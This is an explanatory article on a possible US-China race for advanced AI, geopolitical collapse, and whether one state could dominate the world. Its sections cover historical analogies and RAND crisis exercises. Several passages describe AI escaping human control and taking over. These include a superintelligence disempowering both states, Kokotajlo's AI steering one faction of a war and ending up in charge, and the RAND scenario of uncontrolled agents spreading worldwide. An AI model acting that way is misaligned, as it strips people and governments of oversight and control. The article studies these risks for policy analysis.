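# Emergency state responses to advanced AI, and whether one state could take over the world after an AI race

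## The contest over advanced AI and the ideas needed to follow it

Some analysts think the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could overturn relations between states within months. In the scenario they describe, a trigger event convinces a government that a rival is close to building AI far more capable than any human. The government takes emergency action by seizing its own country's AI companies, sabotaging the rival's data centres or threatening war. The rival responds in kind, and the deterrence, alliances and agreements that had kept the peace break down, which amounts to geopolitical collapse. One state emerges with a lead so large that no other can resist it. Other analysts expect a gradual competition, in which AI shifts power over years or decades and no state comes to rule the rest.

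The idea reached a wide readership through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom asked what would follow if one project gained a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described the contest as one between the United States and China in a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the wartime Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, with the aim of "racing to and acquiring" human-level AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote that recommendation as a sign of how common the language of a race has become in the United States. They think such a race could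 go wrong for the United States in three ways: China could win it, it could start a war, or humans could lose control of the AI.

### From AGI to an intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Unlike a chess engine, which does one such task, an AGI could keep a company's accounts and then debug its software without being rebuilt. Definitions differ in how well the AI must perform. Rendall and colleagues compare it with the most competent humans, while Jacob Stokes, in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), requires human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. A few researchers hold that AGI already exists. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, respondents gave AI a 50 percent chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks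 by 2047, and forecast dates have moved much closer since.

Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the gap could be as wide as the one between people and frogs. Chess may be a better comparison. The best engines beat every grandmaster, and grandmasters often cannot tell why a move was strong until much later. A superintelligence would have a similar advantage in weapons design and persuasion. In 2026, however, the Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of every kind, so an "SI incident" in a White House document could involve an ordinary model.

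The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short if AI takes over AI research, much of which is done at a computer. For example, an engineer takes a partly trained model, picks data for further training, writes the code, runs it, checks the scores and tries again. In 2026, Ben Rank and colleagues built PostTrainBench, a test of whether AI agents can do this job. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in AI ability, may have begun, because coding agents already do so much of the engineering in AI laboratories.

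A hypothetical example shows how an explosion would work. Suppose a laboratory needs twelve months to double the research ability of its best model. The improved model then does the research, and the next doubling takes six months. If each later doubling also takes half as long as the one before, five doublings, a thirty-two-fold gain, fit inside two years. In general, if the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, an endless series of doublings takes a finite time, *T*/(1 − *r*) months, whenever *r* is below 1. At *r* = 1 the doublings keep a steady pace, and above 1 they slow down. No real process would complete the series, because chips and electricity would run out first.

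Much of the disagreement between believers and sceptics is in effect about *r*. Believers point out that the feedback can run through software, chip design and chip manufacture. Software is the quickest route, because code can change overnight while a chip factory takes years to build. Sceptics answer that researchers find the easy ideas first, so each doubling demands more work than the last, and that experiments need computing power, which clever code cannot create. Even a burst of new ideas would not immediately increase national power. The political scientist James Fearon and the defence analyst Paul Scharre both stress that inventions must still pass through procurement and production before anyone can use them. By contrast, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research group, think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if companies keep scaling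 AI and nobody agrees to slow down.

Nobody knows *r* well enough to settle this, which is itself a problem for governments. Officials who believe that *r* is below 1 will expect a rival's modest lead to grow until they can never catch up.

### Second-strike capability

A state has second-strike capability if it can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. The nuclear powers get it mostly by hiding and scattering their forces. They keep submarines at sea, move missiles on trucks and bury others in hardened silos. An attacker who sank nine submarines out of ten would still lose cities to the tenth. A leader who wants the country to survive therefore has no good reason to strike first, which is the usual explanation for why the United States and the Soviet Union went through the Berlin and Cuban crises without a war.

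Nuclear-armed states have still fought each other. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their shared border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, after both had tested nuclear weapons. Both conflicts stayed small, as believers in deterrence would expect, but nobody can test how much nuclear weapons contributed to restraint during the Cold War.

A state with second-strike capability can fall well behind in a contest over AI and still be safe from conquest, because enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. Some analysts worry that a superintelligence could find the submarines and mobile launchers that carry these weapons, or build an impenetrable missile shield. Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such attempts. Rendall and colleagues argue that the fear could do harm even if Fearon is right, because a government that doubts its deterrent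 may be quick to fire in a crisis.

### Who leads in late 2026

The United States leads in advanced AI, China is second, and everybody else is far behind. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal counts forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. The gap in computing power was wider. As of May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters, and China had 15 percent. Those figures are old for this field. China's great strength is that it trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, though the United States attracts the most talented.

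The gap between the models themselves is much smaller. The strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the best Chinese models trail them by some months. Chinese developers release many of their models as open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them. They stay this close with much less computing power partly by copying American models. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a digest of the think tank's work, includes a study by Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum of "adversarial distillation", in which Chinese developers gain unauthorised access to American models and extract their capabilities.

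A lag of some months on public models is only a rough guide to the real balance. Laboratories can keep their strongest systems in house, so the American lead may be longer than it looks. A developer that depends on copying can also follow closely for years without being able to make the next advance on its own. How long a lead in AI lasts, and whether it compounds, is a separate dispute.

The US government is trying to preserve its lead over China in AI chips. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. Four days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, was still the most advanced that China could buy under licence. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve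 humans, Bessent says* (2026), he added that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them while China tried to build its own, and that the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in that effort. Bessent was defending the administration's own policy, so his estimate deserves some caution.

At least in the United States, private companies hold most of the technology. Segal notes that private investment in AI there exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while federal spending on non-defence AI research was about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. The companies understand their models better than any regulator does, and a sudden advance could catch the government unprepared. The government and the companies are also sometimes in conflict. After a dispute with Anthropic over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, even while Anthropic's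 model Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran. In an emergency, Washington would have to act through these companies or override them.

The European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states hope to lead in some part of the industry, such as chips or energy, and to gain from using AI widely even if others invent it. Segal doubts they could ever catch up if AI begins to improve itself.

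### What Washington and Beijing want

American officials talk openly of a race. President Donald Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and the administration has promised to clear away regulation that stands in the way. It is less clear what winning would mean, since Trump and Bessent mostly speak of staying ahead of China, which has no end point. Bessent's stated reason for staying ahead is that the American lead is the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use to break into computer systems.

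Chinese leaders publicly stress control and shared benefits. At the White House in September 2026, President Xi Jinping urged that AI stay "under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), while Trump resisted curbs. A few days later, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for a fair system of global AI governance with the United Nations at its centre, according to *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), a Japanese-language dispatch from the state news agency Xinhua. Governments can easily make such statements, so China's actions are better evidence of its intentions.

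From that evidence, Stokes concludes in the CNAS report that China's approach to AGI is a messy mix. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is "not the North Star" for Chinese developers that it is in Silicon Valley, and it might never become one. Ruby Scanlon, a researcher at CNAS, says the government has pushed hard for "diffusion", the spread of useful AI through the economy. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Remler and Hayum see China as a more aggressive rival. They say the Communist Party treats AI as central to its competition with the United States and uses every means to catch up.

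These readings are compatible, because a government can care a great deal about AI and still want it mainly for factories, hospitals and armies. Wide adoption seems to describe Beijing's aim so far better, but that is weak reassurance about the future. The chips, power stations and engineers needed for adoption would be just as useful in a race to AGI, so Beijing could change its aim quickly and with little outward sign. A government short of chips also has a motive to play down a race it cannot yet win. Still, if Stokes is right, the Commission proposed in 2024 to race a country that had not clearly begun racing, and Rendall and colleagues fear that an all-out American effort would cause China to begin.

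### Talks since the Beijing summit

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. The two countries held their first formal dialogue on AI in September, as part of the trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). By then, Bessent was promoting an alert system that would bring more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", according to Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

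When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to the proposal. They announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House said that both leaders had accepted the term "super intelligence" (SI). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, and the Chinese one has "AI incidents" where the American one has "SI incidents".

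Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

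The leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year. Trump told NBC afterwards that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent described a firmer agreement between the two presidents, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. One version of his wording covers "any military decisions", but the other covers only a "major military operation", which could exclude a great deal of automated targeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported from the summit that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained.

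The two governments' announcements cover accidents and the use of AI in war. They don't limit how capable a model either country may build, and Bessent has said that the competition continues. An alert channel could still help in an emergency. If an AI system escaped its owners' control and damaged computers in the other country, an early warning from the owners would give the victims a reason not to treat the damage as an attack, provided they believed the warning. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

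## What it would mean for one state to take over the world

A decisive strategic advantage is, in Bostrom's words, "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for complete world domination. An actor can have this advantage without ever using it. In *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to the chapter where the term appears, Katja Grace (2014) therefore asks separately whether a leading AI project will gain the advantage and whether it will then use it to run the world.

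How large an advantage a state would need to take over the world depends on what everyone else has. According to EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and domination may take much more than the ability to destroy. Russia could destroy most American cities, for example, but that would not enable it to govern the United States.

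*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a stricter definition, taken from a forthcoming work by Coates. Under this definition, a state with a decisive strategic advantage can get its way "across all levers of power" and stay in that position indefinitely. To gain that advantage, it must also reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to a level its leaders would accept. If a state could impose its will on everyone this year, but its rivals would catch up next year whatever it did, it would arguably meet Bostrom's definition but would not meet Coates's.

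Indefinite control is a demanding requirement. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse think a country or company at the frontier could make a temporary lead permanent by seizing sources of power that nobody has yet exploited. Coates thinks, on technical grounds, that a decisive strategic advantage is unlikely even for a state that alone possesses powerful AI. Still, takeover as most people imagine it needs the stricter definition, because a state that wins a war has not taken over the world if the losers can undo its conquest in a year.

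### Lesser degrees of dominance

A state has military superiority if it would win most of the battles it might fight. The United States had military superiority over North Vietnam and the Taliban but lost both wars. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, gave these examples on the podcast 80,000 Hours to show that technological dominance doesn't reliably produce political dominance. Iraq may be an even clearer case, because American forces took Baghdad in three weeks in 2003 and then spent years failing to control the country.

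Hegemony is a broader kind of leadership. The hegemon writes most of the rules and other states mostly follow them, but they can refuse if they accept the consequences. North Korea, for example, built nuclear weapons at the height of American power. According to Winter-Levy, the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength but can't make it do much against its will.

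Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), add two terms for the upper end of the scale. A state with subnuclear dominance would beat any rival in a contest short of nuclear war, for example with cyberattacks or drones, but its rivals would keep their nuclear deterrent. A state with a strategic monopoly would not be limited by that deterrent and could "reshape world affairs on its own terms". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes this line in its discussion of decisive strategic advantage, which is close to the same idea. Whether AI could move a state from subnuclear dominance to a strategic monopoly depends on whether it could defeat a nuclear arsenal.

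Advocates of racing are often vague about which of these they mean. Aschenbrenner predicts "a decisive economic and military advantage" in *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written of "robust military superiority" for a coalition of democracies, which would offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support. Mateusz, who wrote an essay on the race at the research group Convergence Analysis, treats both phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage". That seems too hasty in Amodei's case, because his plan ends with rivals deciding that a bargain is better than fighting a superior foe, and hegemony or subnuclear dominance could be enough for that. Winter-Levy complains that Bostrom's term itself conflates several different things, and the range of plans people attach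 to it supports his complaint.

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the main features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine or a moral code that everybody enforced on everybody else. A state with a decisive strategic advantage might never create a singleton, and states could form one by treaty without any of them having had that advantage. Bostrom thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, but he gives no date.

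International relations scholars have older terms for the same change. They call the present system anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above the states, and its opposite hierarchy. Rendall and colleagues say a decisive advantage could move the world from anarchy to hierarchy.

### Geopolitical collapse

A breakdown in relations between states counts as geopolitical collapse only if it happens within months, since treaties often lapse and alliances often weaken without anyone calling it a collapse. Communist governments across Eastern Europe lost their grip on power that quickly in the second half of 1989. But a collapse need not produce a world ruler. The United States came out of the Cold War as a hegemon, but China and Russia kept the means to resist it.

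An AI race could end in collapse in three ways. The most obvious is war, in which one state attacks another to stop its AI project and the fighting spreads.

A state could also surrender without a war. In March 1939 Adolf Hitler summoned the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, to Berlin, where Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague. Hácha signed his country over to Germany before morning, and German troops marched in almost unopposed. A government with advanced AI might similarly show a rival that it could disable the rival's power grid and missiles, and then present its terms.

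The remaining form is loss of human control. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* includes the case in which the United States builds a superintelligence it can't control and the AI disempowers both the United States and China. For China, that would be no better than an American victory, while the United States would lose power to the AI instead of ruling. The two governments could therefore fear different things about the same project.

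These forms can overlap. For example, a government that is losing a war might hand more and more of its defence to AI systems it doesn't fully understand, and end up defeated by those systems.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. If any modern state has had a decisive strategic advantage, the United States in those years is the obvious candidate.

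According to declassified government figures, the United States had only nine nuclear weapons in 1946, thirteen in 1947, fifty in 1948 and about 170 in 1949. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that a team needed about two days to assemble each of the early bombs, and that in 1948 only around thirty aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to attack seventy Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. It did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, and it thought the Red Army could still advance quickly into Western Europe.

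Readers of Katja Grace's guide argued over the same question in the comments. Joshua Fox suggested that the United States could have taken over the world with a few bombs in the first year, followed quickly by more. Another reader answered that the Soviet Union had already survived losing a huge part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Harmon's committee was much closer to the second view. On that evidence, the United States lacked a decisive strategic advantage for at least most of the period when it alone had the most powerful weapon ever made. It certainly lacked one in Coates's sense, since the monopoly lasted four years.

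Some people wanted to use it anyway. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured a preventive attack. Between 1945 and 1948 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a famous campaigner against nuclear weapons, argued for an international authority with a monopoly of atomic weapons. Under his plan, the Western powers would press the Soviet Union to join, threaten war if it refused, and fight if the threat failed. Russell thought Soviet leaders would probably give in. After he spoke at Westminster School in November 1948, newspapers reported that he had recommended an attack outright. Scholars still disagree about whether he ever did. For some years he denied having supported preventive war, but in a 1959 BBC interview he accepted that he had, and said that nobody should threaten war without being ready to carry out the threat.

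In 1951, after the United States had lost its nuclear monopoly, Russell predicted that the century would end in human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government, unless something unforeseen happened. None of these came about, because he had underestimated how long hostile nuclear powers could coexist. His error is a reason for caution about claims that the present balance between states can't survive AI.

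The American government instead proposed international control. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan at the United Nations for an authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity. It would punish violators, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet government wanted the bombs gone first. It also knew that countries friendly to the United States could outvote it. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a retelling of Bostrom's chapter, this imbalance would have secured American dominance for a generation. The Soviet government therefore saw the offer to share control of the weapon as a way for the United States to keep that control. Baruch's authority would have needed some of a singleton's power to enforce its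 rules, but it would not have been a singleton because it would have had no say over taxes or borders.

Historians and strategists give several reasons why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or coerce it into submission. One is that it couldn't have won without intolerable losses, as Harmon's committee found. Winter-Levy puts more weight on norms and politics. American leaders didn't think the public would accept an unprovoked nuclear attack, and they didn't want to start another war or be seen as the aggressor. They also thought they had more time before the Soviets built a bomb. In 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most likely date.

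The evidence supports both explanations, and weakness and restraint each partly explain the other. NSC-68, the US government's secret strategy review of April 1950, rejected preventive war both because an attack would probably not make the Kremlin capitulate and because many Americans would find it repugnant. The small stockpile was also partly a choice, since a government bent on ruling the world would have kept its bomb designers together after 1945 and built weapons as fast as it could.

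A lead in AI differs from the American nuclear lead of the 1940s in some ways that could make taking over the world easier and others that could make it harder. Scholars surveyed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, whereas a bomb is a weapon. An atomic bomb could not design a better bomb, crack Soviet codes or run a factory, so the American lead did not compound as a lead in AI might. But the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons then with which to answer an attack, while any state that tried to dominate China or Russia today would face hundreds or thousands of them.

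### The Spanish conquests

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors. In a comment on Katja Grace's guide, Fox gave the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as a clear example of a decisive strategic advantage. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about five hundred soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men.

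Other readers correctly objected that the Spaniards had help. Most of the army that took Tenochtitlan came from Tlaxcala and other enemies of the Aztecs. Smallpox, which the invaders had brought by accident, killed a large part of the city's population before the final siege. Cortés also absorbed hundreds of soldiers whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him, so Fox was wrong to believe that he won without reinforcement. Even so, the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of the city in 1520 and killed many of them. Pizarro arrived just after an Inca civil war, and an independent Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572.

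Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who writes about AI takeover, replied that an advanced AI would have allies too. Its conquest might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them, and it would be in charge when the fighting stopped. His point is fair, because the ability to recruit allies can be part of an advantage. The Spaniards were strong partly because they were good at exploiting the divisions they found on arrival. Many of the peoples who joined them expected to share in the victory but ended up as subjects.

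The conquests are therefore good evidence that a small force can bring down a large empire, but only weak evidence that technology alone can do it, because nobody knows how Cortés would have fared without smallpox. The analogy with a state racing for superintelligence is also weak because neither empire knew that Spain existed until its ships appeared, and neither could strike back at Spain, whereas the United States and China study each other's laboratories and can hit each other's cities within about half an hour.

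### The takeover argument in six premises

Writers on the subject seldom set out the whole argument that a sudden scare about AI would end with one state ruling the world. It has at least six premises:

1. A trigger event moves a government to take emergency action on AI.
2. The action secures it a substantial lead.
3. Rivals fail to stop it, whether by force or by agreement.
4. The lead gives it power over states that have nuclear weapons.
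5. It keeps control of its own AI.
6. It uses its power to rule.

Each premise can fail on its own, with different results. If the second fails, the government may have caused alarm for no benefit, perhaps by taking over companies that then work more slowly. If the third fails, there is a war or a treaty. If the fourth fails, several states can still resist each other, much as they can now. If the fifth fails, an AI may take over instead. If only the sixth fails, one state could dominate the others but chooses not to. The probability that all the premises hold depends on how they affect each other, which is a matter for forecasters.

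Mateusz divides the case for racing differently. One thesis is that AI capable of giving a superpower a decisive strategic advantage is possible. Another is that the United States could build it soon enough to justify the cost. Two more are that American domination would be good, and that racing for it is the best strategy even after rivals respond. The first two are easy to confuse, but someone can believe that superintelligence would eventually be powerful enough to conquer the world and still doubt that any particular government will build it far enough ahead of the others.

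A geopolitical collapse requires much less than all six premises. Patell and Guest point out that war could break out even if a decisive strategic advantage is technically impossible, because rivals only have to believe that the United States is about to get one.

### Would a dominant state choose to rule?

The American record gives some reason to doubt the sixth premise. Mateusz notes that the United States didn't strike Moscow in the 1950s, when the American arsenal was far larger than the Soviet one, or Pyongyang in the early 2000s, as North Korea approached its first bomb. The occupation of Japan is perhaps a better test. The United States had complete power over the country after 1945, and American officials drafted its new constitution. The United States ended the occupation in 1952, keeping its bases and gaining an ally.

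Another of Mateusz's examples, North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, is weaker. Its few dozen to few hundred inhabitants have Stone Age tools and have met outsiders with violence. Mateusz suggests that even this enormous technological gap isn't enough for industrial countries to impose their will in a morally acceptable way. But India could occupy the island in a day and simply has no reason to, while a state that had just won a race against a hostile superpower would have plenty of reasons to impose its will.

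The premise also depends on who wins. The Soviet Union had as much power over Hungary as the United States had over Japan, and it sent in tanks when Hungarians tried to leave its bloc in 1956. Mateusz cites the political scientist David Kang, who argues that China has historically wanted to lead its region without conquering it. But China's habits as a regional power may not be a good guide to how it would behave with power over the whole world, and the same goes for American habits.

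Bostrom gives three reasons why human governments pass up chances to dominate: they are averse to risk, they can't rely on their own side to stay united, and the toll in lives and money would be appalling. He thinks these reasons would hold back an AI much less. To illustrate the first, suppose a government values its present position at 1, ruin at 0 and ruling the world at *w*. An attempt that succeeds with probability *q*, and otherwise ends in ruin, is worth making only if *q* × *w* is greater than 1, or *q* > 1/*w*. The chance of success would have to exceed about 91 percent for a comfortable country that values world rule at 1.1, but only 1 percent for an AI that values it at 100.

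A state with superintelligence would still be a human organisation with a human attitude to risk, but other restraints on it could weaken. Dialogue Review imagines a country that could disarm all the others at the flick of a switch, without killing anyone. Horror at mass killing helped to protect Soviet cities in 1948, but it would do little to prevent a disarmament that killed no one. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that automation could also remove the need for consent at home. Even a dictator relies on supporters to run the state and put down revolts, and those supporters can refuse. If obedient AI officials and soldiers replaced them, a president could order machines to subdue the world even if human generals might have refused.

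Doubt may be a more durable restraint. Winter-Levy's colleague Nikita Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system's report that it had found every Chinese nuclear weapon, when nobody could test the report in advance. A leader with much to lose might reasonably wait. But waiting is also risky, because in one of Patell and Guest's models, a rival left alone could develop powerful AI of its own and erase the advantage.

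One state could come to dominate the world without anyone wanting an empire, which is the best reason to take the sixth premise seriously. A well-meaning government might ask only that no other country build a superintelligence. To enforce this, it would need to watch data centres and chip factories everywhere and act against any state that refused. It would then be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, which is the first of the powers by which Bostrom defines a singleton, even if other countries still set their own taxes and chose their own leaders. A dominant state seems considerably more likely to rule in this limited way than to govern the world directly, though it could abandon the limits whenever it chose.

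The leading state's intentions could also change, because leaders leave office and those who stay may grow more aggressive as domination comes within reach. Patell and Guest call this the type-shift problem. They call the worst outcome "trampling", the use of an AI advantage to threaten another country's survival. In their model, a rival believes the leading state is restrained now but sees a probability *p* that it will turn aggressive once it has the power. War would do the rival harm *c*, and being trampled would do it harm *V*. The rival prefers war if *p* × *V* is greater than *c*, or *p* > *c*/*V*. If trampling would be ten times as bad as war, the rival prefers war at any probability above 10 percent.

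The model makes war look more attractive than it would probably be in practice. It assumes that the leading state will get a decisive strategic advantage if nobody attacks, and that an attack would prevent this. If the rival thought the leader had only a 50 percent chance of getting the advantage, the threshold would double to 20 percent.

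## Events that could set off emergency action by governments

The takeover argument starts with a trigger event, a development that convinces a government it must act on AI at once. Governments can move fast after a shock. The United States began bombing Afghanistan twenty-six days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although its president had planned to reduce the country's commitments abroad. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) cite that reversal, along with the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, to argue that events may force Washington to remake its AI policy too. Officials could foresee many of the trends behind those events but mostly failed to plan for their worst possible outcomes.

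With AI, a government might be unsure whether a triggering event had happened at all, whereas nobody doubted that the Twin Towers had fallen. Its uncertainty would depend on whether the event was a leap in capability, a rival's secret project, the theft of a leading model or a disaster caused by AI.

### Leaps in capability and secret projects

A government could take emergency action if a company told it that the company's newest model can replace most of its researchers. Officials who expect AI progress to compound would believe that each week of delay sets their country further back. According to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, some officials also think the first country to reach AGI might be able to take an adversary's nuclear arsenal offline. A much narrower advance could also be urgent, because a model that finds security flaws faster than engineers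 can repair them is dangerous as soon as someone misuses it.

A company's claim to have built AGI isn't enough evidence for emergency action. The company may want investment, contracts or cheap electricity, and it can make the claim truthfully by choosing a definition that its model meets. Officials could test the model themselves, but a good test takes time and expertise. They might also learn of the advance months late, since a laboratory can use a model internally without telling anyone.

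Reports about a foreign project are even harder to judge. In 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Fear of a German bomb drove the American programme for years, but the Germans never came close to building one. American investigators only established this in late 1944, and the Manhattan Project continued anyway. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq partly because of weapons programmes that Iraq had already abandoned.

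A government might act on a report that a rival has a secret project close to AGI, even while thinking the report was probably wrong. Suppose an intelligence agency thinks there is a 5 percent chance that such a project exists, and then a source reports one. The agency would get such a report 80 percent of the time if the project existed, and 10 percent if it didn't, because sources exaggerate and rivals bluff. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises to (0.05 × 0.8)/(0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 30 percent. Few presidents would ignore a 30 percent chance of something they regarded as a threat to the country's survival.

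Satellites can photograph a data centre, and analysts can estimate how much power it uses, but neither method shows what the chips are computing. CNAS advises the US government to develop a better way to track the inputs to AGI, and to rehearse when and how it might stop China from developing AGI. Better tracking would reduce false alarms. Rehearsals could be useful but are riskier, because a government that has practised intervening may be quicker to do it.

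### Stolen models and AI disasters

A thief with enough chips could run a stolen AI model within days, because the model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. A government that discovered the theft would have little time to stop the thief from using the model, and it could never be sure of destroying every copy. The scenario *AI 2027* includes a theft of this kind. Stolen nuclear secrets took longer to use in the case of the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who gave Soviet intelligence a description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union still needed four years to make the plutonium and test a copy, and Fuchs confessed only after the test.

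A developer might not notice that its model's weights had been stolen, because the original file would still be there. If a rival released a suspiciously similar model, the rival might have stolen the weights, trained its model on the original model's answers, or done good research. A thief without skilled researchers would also have trouble building the next model, so the theft might harm the victim much less than it first appeared to.

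The United States and China both take threats to their AI models seriously. In June 2026 Trump told national security agencies to guard leading models and their data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). A month later Chinese officials were considering a national security law against AI theft and had met Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss restricting access to the companies' models (Zafar 2026, *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft*). The think tank CNAS advises the United States to prepare to steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

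After a disaster, the harm would be obvious, but it could be very unclear who was responsible. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran an exercise on this problem four times at RAND, an American research organisation, and described it in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. Participants played the president's senior national security officials during a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through computer networks worldwide.

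The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A president who retaliated against China in the first week would have hit the wrong target. Waiting was also dangerous, because many participants thought that by the time they knew the culprit, the agents had spread too far for any effective response. They wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure and a plan for finding and shutting down infected machines to be in place before any such attack.

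RAND also ran ten exercises, with 119 participants, about a virus made with the help of AI. Based on these exercises, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes capabilities such as early warning of outbreaks and better intelligence. A virus could be slower to identify than a cyberattack, because doctors would first have to notice the outbreak and then work out that it was not natural.

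### The Two Moonshots exercise

These exercises belong to a series called Infinite Potential. Girven, who works on the series at RAND, counts 52 runs of nine different crises within about a year. RAND published the first results from the series in October 2025, covering a scenario that combines a rival's project with a leap in capability at home. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of this scenario.

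In the first turn, American intelligence agencies reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. That is nearly twice what private investors put into American AI in 2024, although spending has grown quickly since then. In the second turn, a leading American company asked for direct government support because it had passed a performance threshold that it claimed amounted to AGI. A facilitator played the national security adviser, and the participants had to recommend a course of action to the president.

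Participants first had to decide how much to believe the claims from China and the company. China's timetable implied that AGI was a year away, and the company made an even bolder claim while asking for help. Participants also debated what was holding American companies back. They often recommended more investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data.

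Participants disagreed mainly about whether the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting benefit, known as a first-mover advantage. Those who believed in this advantage wanted a more aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. They also considered more seriously measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more likely.

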